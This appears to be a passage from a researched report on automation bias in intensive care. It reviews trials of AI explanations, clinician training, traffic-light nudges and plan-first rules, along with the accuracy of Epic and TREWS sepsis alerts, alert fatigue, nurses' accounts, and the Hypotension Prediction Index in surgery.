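A study in Vienna made the same comparison for a different ICU decision. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) gave 32 anaesthetists and intensivists the paper records of 59 real, critically ill ward patients and asked them to imagine a pandemic with too few ICU beds. For each patient, the doctors estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an AI system's estimate, gave a second estimate and then chose between admission and palliative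 care. They believed they were using two independent AI systems, one of which gave explanations, but both showed the same estimate for a given patient, and the explanation appeared at random.

The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 30% of evaluations the doctor did not change their estimate, and in the others the median change was half the distance to the AI's estimate, which Laxar and colleagues call "meeting halfway".

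The median change was only four percentage points, but even that could affect who gets a bed. In the team's statistical model, each extra percentage point of estimated survival multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16, and a patient with an estimated survival of about 51% had a 50% chance of admission. Raising that patient's estimate by four points would multiply the odds by 1.16⁴, or about 1.8, and increase the chance of admission to about 64%.

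The explanation was a chart of the factors behind the estimate, some real and some fictional, with values the researchers had generated at random. Since the chart contained no information about the patient, it could not have helped anyone catch an error, and the result is only weak evidence about what a good explanation might do. But the doctors seem to have trusted it. When the team contacted them again in February 2023, at least seven months after the experiment, those who remembered the two systems rated their trust in the one with explanations at a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the other.

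Explanations can also lower trust when the advice is right. In *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024) showed 47 critical care physicians in Israel a system that predicted bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). One version displayed the ten features that most influenced the algorithm's predictions, and the others displayed the measurements that doctors normally use. Physicians who saw the algorithm's features trusted the system less, although every prediction was accurate. However, physicians agreed with the predictions about equally often whichever version they saw.

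The wider evidence is mixed. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. In three studies, clinicians were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with an explanation. Most of the review's 45 studies concerned medical images, and an explanation that marks part of an X-ray may work differently from one that lists the variables behind a recommended dose.

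Language models may do better because they can explain their reasoning in ordinary prose, which a doctor can follow and dispute. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment with written cases, explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. But fluent prose can make a wrong answer more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before judging the case themselves.

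### Training

Training relies on doctors remembering a general warning and applying it when a particular piece of advice is wrong. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan studied physicians who had already had such training, though not in intensive care. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether they remained vulnerable to the AI's errors when they were free not to use it.

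*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

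Bad AI advice could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because everyone had received it. The comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm from bad advice. The team would have needed a third group working without AI, like the baseline cases in the Michigan study, to separate the two effects.

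Other evidence on training is limited and rather discouraging. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which knowledge of AI made no difference to performance and another in which it was associated with worse decisions. Medical schools have begun testing a combination of a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and a chatbot exercise. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes one such pilot for second-year students, but notes that researchers have done little to measure automation bias at that stage of training.

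General AI literacy may be the wrong thing to teach ICU doctors, who probably gain little from hearing that AI can be wrong. They might gain more from seeing a dozen cases in which their unit's own sepsis model gave bad advice, such as those of patients with abnormal results across several organ systems, because this would at least show them when to be suspicious. This training seems not to have been trialled in intensive care, and it would need repeating whenever the supplier changed the model.

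### Prompts

A prompt relies less on the doctor's memory because it appears alongside the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, also outside intensive care, of what the researchers call a behavioural nudge. The participants were 72 physicians with training in AI (the entry requirement was at least ten hours, according to the trial listing site DecenTrialz). They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

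One randomised group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic idea of how often it is right, and a rating for each case. The rating, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light, was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group graded the answers against an expert rubric. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

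This is the best result for any of the remedies, because it comes from a randomised comparison in which half the advice was wrong. However, the confidence interval is wide, so the effect could be anything from trivial to large. The trial tested the two parts of the nudge together, so it is unclear which one helped. Besides reminding the doctor to think, the traffic light gives a second opinion from three other models, and its value depends on those models being right when ChatGPT is wrong.

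That may be reasonable for a written diagnostic case with a known answer. It is less likely to be reasonable for a noradrenaline dose in sepsis, where nobody knows the right answer and several models may have been trained on the same hospital records. If the models make the same error, the light will be green when the advice is wrong, and a doctor may check less carefully than she would have without the light.

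Red lights would also be less reliable in a real unit, where bad advice is much rarer than in the trial. Suppose, to use invented figures, the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, eight out of nine red lights are correct. If 2% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 16 correct red lights and 98 false ones, so about one in seven is correct.

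Developers could instead have the software show nothing when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Among the 78 who had used a decision support system before, the AI's advice lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, and hiding the uncertain predictions reversed the entire loss. Among the 181 who had not, accuracy fell by 12 points, and hiding the uncertain predictions recovered only 3. Their rate of missed diagnoses (false negatives) was also 13 points higher than when they worked alone, compared with 2 points higher for the experienced group.

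This is probably because newcomers took a blank screen as reassurance, an error of omission. The clinicians were not randomised by experience, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But a unit that introduces such a system will start with mostly inexperienced users, the group it protected least.

### What the display contains

The sepsis interface studies from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh show in more detail how doctors use on-screen information. In the 2023 think-aloud study of 24 ICU clinicians, Sivaraman and colleagues compared four displays. The first had no AI, the second gave the recommendation in plain text, the third added a chart of the five variables that most influenced which of the model's states the patient was placed in, and the fourth ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each.

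Clinicians found the advice more useful with the chart of variables than in plain text, and the chart gave them more confidence in the AI. But they followed the full recommendation about equally often whichever version they saw. They rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no AI. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could account for some of these differences.

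The extra difficulty might be a good sign, if it means clinicians were thinking harder. One clinician expected the recommendation to depend on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, but found that the chart emphasised blood urea instead. The clinician described having to "spend a little bit more mental energy" working out where the advice came from. Explanations are supposed to prompt that effort, but on a ward round it leaves less time for the next patient.

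The clinicians also differed in how they used the advice, so a single design is unlikely to suit them all. Seven ignored it and 12 negotiated. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation whole, and tended to accept it when they felt unsure. Two accepted some part of it in every decision. Better displays can do little for clinicians who no longer look at the advice. Those who defer to it when unsure are most vulnerable to the model's errors in difficult cases, where the model may also be weak.

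Eleven of the 24 said they would want to examine the patient further before deciding, for instance by ultrasound or by raising the legs to see whether blood pressure improved. The software had none of this information. A display could therefore be more useful if it suggested what to check next. The same group moved in roughly that direction in its next study.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI's output into eight kinds of information, called reasoning cues. Some describe what is typical or unusual about a patient. Others give a risk score, show whether risk differs between treatments, or report what clinicians did for similar patients and whether those clinicians agreed. The last two mention or recommend a plan. The researchers followed six ICU teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. They then asked 25 fellows, doctors in advanced specialist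 training, to think aloud while working through four complex sepsis cases. Each fellow saw three cases with different AI displays and one without AI.

The team identified 11 ways in which the cues influenced reasoning. One of the strongest came from mentioning an option. For a man in his 70s who had received a lot of fluid, 12 of the 19 fellows whose screen mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered them, and nine of the 12 then gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. Mentioning an option is useful if the doctor has overlooked a good treatment, but nothing in the study suggests that doctors would be less likely to consider a bad option if the screen mentioned it.

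Unusual findings prompted doctors to check. One display flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease, although the case notes mentioned a recent scan that showed none. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag looked for more evidence, decided that the disease had resolved and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. The researchers saw no influence from the list of typical features, which most resembles a standard AI explanation. Perhaps so many explanations fail because they show doctors what they already know about the patient, when a doctor looking for an error needs to see what doesn't fit.

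The study did not measure whether the cues improved decisions, and only five or six fellows saw each display for a given case, so its results are ideas to test in a trial. The fellows' one clear preference was to assess the patient before seeing the software's output. One said, "I still want to look through first myself".

### Asking for the doctor's own plan first

A hospital could make that preference a rule by having the software hide its recommendation until the doctor enters a plan. She could then compare the advice with her plan, and the software's number could not become the starting point for her own. Columbia DBMI describes research that supports this idea, in which clinicians deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming a judgement.

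It is less clear whether clinicians who make a plan before seeing the AI's advice also make better decisions. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians in it performed better when they saw the advice first. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues tested both orders in diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both improved performance compared with conventional resources. These findings are compatible if the order mainly affects how much doctors defer to the AI. Deferring helps when the AI is better than the doctor and does harm when it is worse, so asking for a plan first would protect against bad advice but lose some of the benefit of good advice.

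A written plan does not remove the AI's influence. Doctors in the Imperial simulation and the Vienna study all recorded their own answer first, and many still moved towards the advice. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so nobody knows how much further those doctors would have moved otherwise. Healthcare in Europe's *Assistance of AI in the decision-making process of clinicians* (2023) reports that the clinicians who ignored the sepsis advice had mostly decided before they looked at it. Writing down a plan also risks making doctors even less willing to change it.

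The clinician's plan should also stay hidden from the software until it has produced its advice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, warn that a clinician's input can steer a model toward good or bad advice. If a language model reads a clinician's mistaken plan and then agrees with it, the hospital no longer has an independent check on that plan.

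The time the rule takes depends on whether the doctor would have made the decision anyway. In a 12-bed unit where the software makes a recommendation for each patient every four hours, there are 72 recommendations a day. If the doctor already has a dose in mind and needs 20 seconds to enter it, the rule takes 24 minutes a day across the unit. (The bed count and the 20 seconds are invented.) If she has to review the patient first, the 80 seconds per case from the Imperial prescribing experiment is a better guide, and the total rises to 96 minutes. On a German ward round, 80 seconds is almost a third of the average time per patient.

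A unit could reduce this by asking for a plan only when the recommended dose is far from the current one. The doctor could then infer from the request that the advice was unusual, though that hint might be useful. The rule cannot work for alerts, because a sepsis alert has to interrupt the doctor before she has thought about sepsis. Delaying it until she had written down her own assessment would defeat its purpose.

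### What survives time pressure

Of these remedies, researchers have tested only explanations on intensive care doctors working to a time limit. The Vienna doctors had a generous four hours for 59 patients, or about four minutes each, and typically finished with an hour to spare. The explanation made no difference, but the study included no deliberately wrong advice, so it could not show whether doctors caught errors. The doctors in the Imperial simulation were under no time pressure, and Katzburg and colleagues set no time limit.

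Evidence from other fields suggests that time pressure makes the problem worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but did move participants closer to the wrong answer, though this finding is tentative because there were few such cases. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that time limits made clinicians worse at diagnosis without AI, and that AI advice restored their performance to that of colleagues without time limits. Good AI advice may therefore help the busiest doctors most, but they may also be the most easily misled by bad advice.

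Reading an explanation or writing a plan takes time that a busy doctor lacks. Training takes no time at the bedside, but the Lahore physicians had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice contained errors. A traffic light takes only a moment to read, so it is the most promising option for a busy unit, but its only good result comes from written diagnostic cases. A doctor who sees a red light beside a noradrenaline dose still has to work out what is wrong with the dose and what to give instead.

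## What happens when AI advice reaches real intensive care patients?

Studies of real patients more often show whether software changed care or survival than whether staff judged its advice well. This is because intensive care units often record neither the advice a doctor saw nor what she did next, whereas researchers running a simulation know both.

### Trials in intensive care

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho searched for every randomised trial, up to November 2025, of software meant to influence decisions in adult ICUs in real time (*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, 2026). They found only ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support.

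In eight of the ten trials, AI improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised deterioration, how closely they followed a protocol or how stable they kept the patient. It reduced deaths in only two, one using a sepsis prediction model and the other a machine-learning early-warning system. Most trials showed no consistent effect on patient outcomes.

Munoz and colleagues found that trial reports were also often incomplete on how clinicians interacted with the AI, which makes a negative result hard to interpret. Suppose, hypothetically, that following the advice lowers a patient's risk of death by four percentage points, but the advice changes treatment for only a quarter of patients. The average risk would fall by one point, which a trial could easily miss. A trial would also show no effect if doctors always followed advice that was useless. In the first case the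 hospital needs to change how staff use the software, and in the second it needs different software, but the trial results cannot distinguish the two without a record of what clinicians did. Without that record, a trial that finds no harm also cannot show whether doctors rejected bad advice or never received any.

### How staff answered one sepsis alert

Some of the most detailed figures on how staff respond come from the sepsis warning system TREWS, which covers whole hospitals, not just ICUs. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years and produced 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

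Adams and colleagues published the best-known result about TREWS in 2022. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Scientific American reported that year that the results "suggest TREWS led to earlier sepsis diagnosis and reduced mortality". *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* also attributes the difference to prompt action.

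However, every patient in that comparison had an alert. It compared patients whose alerts staff confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts they didn't, and the two groups probably differed from the start. Sepsis is easy to confirm in a feverish patient with a chest infection and falling blood pressure. It is harder to confirm in a patient whose only sign is confusion, and delay is more dangerous for her with or without the software.

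An invented example of 1,000 patients with sepsis, and an alert that helps none of them, shows how large this effect can be. In 600 patients the signs are obvious, and 10% of them die. In the other 400 the signs are unclear, and 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts in the first group and 30% in the second. This gives 600 patients with promptly confirmed alerts, of whom 72 die (12%). Of the remaining 400 patients, 68 die (17%). Comparing these two death rates makes the alert appear to save five lives per 100 patients.

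Adjusting for severity, as the TREWS researchers did, removes only differences that are in the patient record. It can't fully account for how ill a patient looked from the end of the bed, or for a night so busy that staff were late both in responding to the alert and in giving antibiotics. Some of the 3.3 points may be a real benefit, but the study can't show how much.

### Turning alerts on at random

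A fairer test is to switch the alert on for some patients and off for others at random, then compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not staff responded to the alert. Few studies of sepsis alerts have used this design. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of alerts in emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to patients, and one of those three was randomised.

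*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomised trials of alerts in emergency departments. In one, which included 598 patients with sepsis, the alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert, compared with 3.0 hours without it, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% in the control group. The median time was only four minutes shorter (46 minutes compared with 50), so the alert probably mattered most for patients who were close to the one-hour limit.

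Non-randomised studies have reported larger benefits. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes an emergency department where deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after it introduced a sepsis alert for nurses. Other changes in care over the same period could have contributed. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, July 2026) reported an 18% reduction in mortality at an American hospital group. The group combined the Deterioration Index, a risk score from the health record company Epic, with automatic alerts to rapid response teams, the staff who attend deteriorating patients. The result therefore doesn't show how much the score contributed on its own.

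The clearest warning about alerts comes from *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a trial of a pop-up at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software applied a fixed rule to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. It did not use machine learning, but it reached staff in the same way as many AI alerts. When a clinician opened the chart of a patient who met the rule, the computer randomly assigned that patient to visible alerts or to silent ones, which it logged but did not show. The pop-up offered a set of low-risk tests and recommended no treatment.

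The trial included 6,030 patients, 32% of them in intensive care. The software generated 226,316 alerts, including silent ones, or about 38 per patient. A median of seven clinicians per patient triggered these alerts by opening the patient's chart. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the other group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The result was similar inside and outside the ICU.

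Staff clearly noticed the pop-up. They ordered intravenous fluid for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the other group, and recorded the kidney injury for 70% and 63% respectively. Judged by these steps alone, the alert would have seemed a modest success, which is a reason for caution about the eight ICU trials in which a process measure improved.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the silent group (8.6%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, and adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced it but did not remove it. The death rate in the silent group matched the rate at these hospitals two years earlier, so the gap was not simply due to unusually few deaths in that group.

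Wilson and colleagues found no cause for the deaths. Extra fluid did not explain them, nor did the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. They suggest that the pop-up may have distracted staff from more important work, or prompted them to act when nothing was needed. Larger hospitals may also have had other safeguards, for instance against wrong drug doses. The team had planned to compare hospitals, but grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and it treats the finding as a hypothesis to test. The ethics boards had allowed the trial to proceed without patients' consent because a pop-up seemed harmless. Despite the uncertainty about the finding, the team concluded that this assumption was wrong.

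Later work has not shown that kidney alerts save lives. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in mortality. Kidney injury progressed less often with alerts, but patients received more dialysis. The results seem to depend on the type of study. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial report, notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, while the three earlier randomised trials found less benefit and some signs of harm. Impressive before-and-after results for sepsis alerts may therefore also overstate the benefit.

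### How many alerts are true

Hospitals widely adopted sepsis alerts before outsiders had checked their accuracy. By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it that year on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model would have raised an alert in 18% of the stays, but it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

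Epic had reported much better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay, but it does not reliably show when the sepsis began, which makes it hard to judge whether an alert came early enough to be useful.

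Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found that it outperformed the first version at all of them. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Depending on the health system, the model flagged patients a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, which would be enough time to act. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

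Most alerts are false even for this better model, mainly because sepsis is uncommon among hospital patients. Let *p* be the share of patients who develop sepsis, *s* the sensitivity (the share of those patients whom the software flags) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of patients without sepsis whom it flags anyway). Then

share of true alerts = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

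*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives all three figures for the second Epic model at three hospitals near Boston, where it ran without staff seeing its scores. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, sensitivity was 62% and the false-alarm rate was 12.4%. At these rates, 330 of 10,000 patients would develop sepsis, and the software would flag 205 of them and miss 125. It would also flag 1,199 of the 9,670 patients without sepsis, so about 15% of the 1,404 flagged patients would have sepsis.

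Sepsis is more common in intensive care, which should raise the share of alerts that are true. If *p* rose to 20% and nothing else changed, that share would be 56%. But the false-alarm rate also tends to rise when patients are sicker, as the Boston results for different age groups suggest, so the improvement may be smaller.

| Age | Developed sepsis | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Share of true alerts |
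|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 32.2% | 13.7% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest. But a smaller share of the oldest group's alerts were true, because the software flagged almost a third of the patients in that group who did not have sepsis. ICU patients may well resemble the oldest group, since nearly all of them have abnormal measurements. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that sepsis models work better in emergency departments than in ICUs. A hospital therefore needs to measure the share of true alerts in its own ICU, because it cannot infer that share from a hospital-wide figure.

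These calculations count each patient once, but the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and one patient can trigger many alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues checked the scores hour by hour, only 4% of alerts were followed by sepsis within eight hours, or one true alert for every 24 false ones. This hourly measure is closer to what a doctor or nurse would experience on a shift. Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version of the model, and adjusting it to local patients would probably improve the ratio. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had made that adjustment, but they would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

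### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard alerts, including important ones, because there are so many of them. Ignoring most alerts can be a sensible use of time, even though the name suggests a failing of tired staff. If one alert in 25 is true and each alert takes three minutes to check (an invented figure), staff spend 75 minutes for every true alert. A doctor makes about 50 other decisions in that time, at the pace Hieber and colleagues recorded in a German surgical ICU.

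A correct alert also helps only if the doctor has not already recognised the problem. In the 2021 Michigan validation, the first Epic model flagged 6,971 patients. Only 183 of them had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert could have improved treatment for one in every 38 flagged patients. This may be partly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its alerts reflected a suspicion the doctor had already acted on.

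A doctor who habitually ignores alerts ignores the true ones too. If she checked a random one in ten of the alerts in the Boston example, she would look into about 20 of the 205 true ones and ignore the other 185. This would do no harm if she watched her patients as closely as she did before the hospital installed the software. But she may not, because people tend to rely on warning systems, and several clinicians who dismiss the same alert may each assume that a colleague has dealt with it. Either can lead to an error of omission in a patient whom the software had correctly identified.

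There is little good evidence on how often staff ignore sepsis alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. But the study it cites for this figure is a comparison of early-warning scores, so the figure needs a better source before anyone relies on it. The 89% response to TREWS, if typical, suggests that staff do not inevitably ignore alerts.

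Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting them for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but note that it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model became worse at telling patients who would soon develop sepsis from the rest. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They think early false alerts were common in patients who developed sepsis later, so the mute hid the alerts that would have mattered.

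Patients can also go without an alert because the software has too little data. During the first hour, the second Epic model gives no reliable score to a patient without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, so a clinician would have been wrong to take the absence of an alert as reassurance in those cases.

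### What nurses report

Nurses do much of the work of answering alerts. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, told a reporter in 2025 that with so many false alarms "it's hard to even tell when it's accurate" (*As AI nurses reshape hospital care human nurses are pushing back*, carried in Manila Bulletin). E.C. Mitchell, an ICU nurse in California who also serves on a rapid response team, told the magazine of National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, that he could spend close to an hour following up false alerts. He has to call the senior doctor about each one, and both then write a report. He said the system rarely catches the patients who are in trouble, and that he finds them by asking their nurses if they are worried about anyone.

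In National Nurses United's survey *Risky Business*, 29% of nurses said they could not override the software when they disagreed with its classification of a patient. These nurses may have had the information, time and competence to oversee the software, but they lacked the authority. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

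A longer account, Wells and Park's *AI Comes for Nursing* (November 2026), follows a fictional nurse, Susan, through a 12-hour night shift in which she deals with at least eight kinds of AI. While she is checking on one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her with an alert about another, and she spends much of the night correcting summaries and orders written by software. Wells and Park based Susan on real nurses' experiences and drew their list of tools from focus groups, industry sources and news reports. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors.

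This is advocacy research published by the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry. In Wells's *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, from May 2026, the institute called healthcare "ground zero for AI companies". Focus groups can reveal problems that are missing from a hospital's own figures, such as the burden of interruptions, but not how many nurses have those problems. The report's composite shift also combines into one night events that several people may have experienced over months. Wells and Park look closely at three tools, used for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting, so their report is weaker evidence on sepsis alerts than on the total load that software places on a nurse.

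*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a peer-reviewed study based on interviews with clinicians who used TREWS, gives a more favourable picture, and its title states its main conclusion. The two accounts are easier to reconcile because they concern different software. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, while fewer than 20% of alerts had been correct in other hospitals that used criteria like those TREWS replaced. A nurse has good reason to work with a system whose alerts are right more than a third of the time, but not with one that gives 24 false alerts for each true one.

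Clinicians had also influenced when TREWS raised an alert. In response to their feedback, the version at the hospital where the interviews took place alerted staff only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. This probably reduced false alerts but gave staff less warning, and the people who answer the alerts are well placed to judge that trade-off. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes a broader case for involving them in Hagland's *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, an interview from November 2026. The interview also covers the work a new tool can add to a nurse's shift.

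## Can an anaesthetist supervise AI when decisions take seconds?

A nurse who answers a sepsis alert usually has a few minutes to check it, but in an operating theatre the patient's blood pressure may already have dropped by the time the anaesthetist finishes checking an AI recommendation. The anaesthetist therefore has to supervise by deciding beforehand what the software should aim for and the limits it must stay within, watching both the patient and the machine, and taking over when something looks wrong.

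How much an anaesthetist has to do in those seconds depends on the software. A program that predicts low blood pressure leaves every treatment to her, while a closed-loop system (level A3 in Liu and Liu's scheme) changes the drug dose before she has seen any reason to change it.

### A warning before the pressure falls

The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by the American company Edwards Lifesciences, uses the arterial pressure waveform, the curve that pressure traces with each heartbeat, measured through a catheter in an artery or a cuff around a finger. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) report in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection* that the developers examined 3,022 features of the waveform and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome,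 turns these into a number from 0 to 100 that rises with the risk that mean arterial pressure will stay below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The developers trained the software to predict such falls 5, 10 and 15 minutes ahead.

In most trials, anaesthetists were told to act when the index passed 80 or 85. They then had to work out why the pressure was about to fall, because a patient who has lost fluid needs different treatment from one whose blood vessels have relaxed. In one protocol, they had to read four more measurements before choosing between fluid, a vasopressor and a drug that strengthens the heartbeat.

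### What earlier treatment achieved

Researchers usually measure hypotension (low blood pressure) as a time-weighted average, which combines how far the pressure fell below 65 mmHg with how long it stayed there. If a patient spends 10 minutes at 60 mmHg during 200 minutes of monitoring, the average is 5 × 10 / 200 = 0.25 mmHg.

The first randomised trials, in 2020, had conflicting results. In one, by Wijnberge and colleagues, patients monitored with the index had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care (Duarte-Medrano, Nuño-Lámbarri and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing a Hybrid Decision-Making Model in Anesthesiology*). In the other, by Maheshwari and colleagues, the index made no difference, and clinicians did not act on many of the alerts. Patients had less hypotension in the episodes where clinicians acted, but those episodes may have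 differed from the others from the start, as the promptly confirmed sepsis alerts in the TREWS study probably did.

Two later trials again favoured the index. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (2021) found less hypotension, but more hypertension and more use of the vasopressor phenylephrine. *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension in patients undergoing general anaesthesia* (2024) found the largest relative difference of the four trials.

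| Trial | Patients | Hypotension with the index (mmHg) | Hypotension without it (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijnberge, 2020 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Maheshwari, 2020 | 214 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2021 trial | 99 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 2024 trial | 60 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

A weakness in the 2024 trial helps to explain its result. Anaesthetists in the index group started treatment when the index passed 85, but those in the control group waited until pressure fell below 65 mmHg, when patients were already hypotensive. The trial shows that early treatment prevents low pressure, which few anaesthetists would doubt. It would have tested the index better if the control group had started treatment at, say, 75 mmHg.

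Reducing hypotension matters only if patients do better afterwards, and the evidence on that conflicts. Dost and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which treatment guided by the index was associated with fewer major complications (relative risk 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.90). *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which found no such benefit among 917 patients at 28 hospitals in Spain and Jordan. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients in the index group and 7.0% in the standard care group (risk ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49), so the trial cannot rule out a meaningful benefit or harm. The team had planned it to detect a halving of kidney injury, from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic for a monitor.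 Rates of complications of any kind were also similar, at 31.9% with the index and 29.7% without it. The index did change treatment, since 89.1% of patients in that group received drugs to support blood pressure or the heart, compared with 76.9% under standard care.

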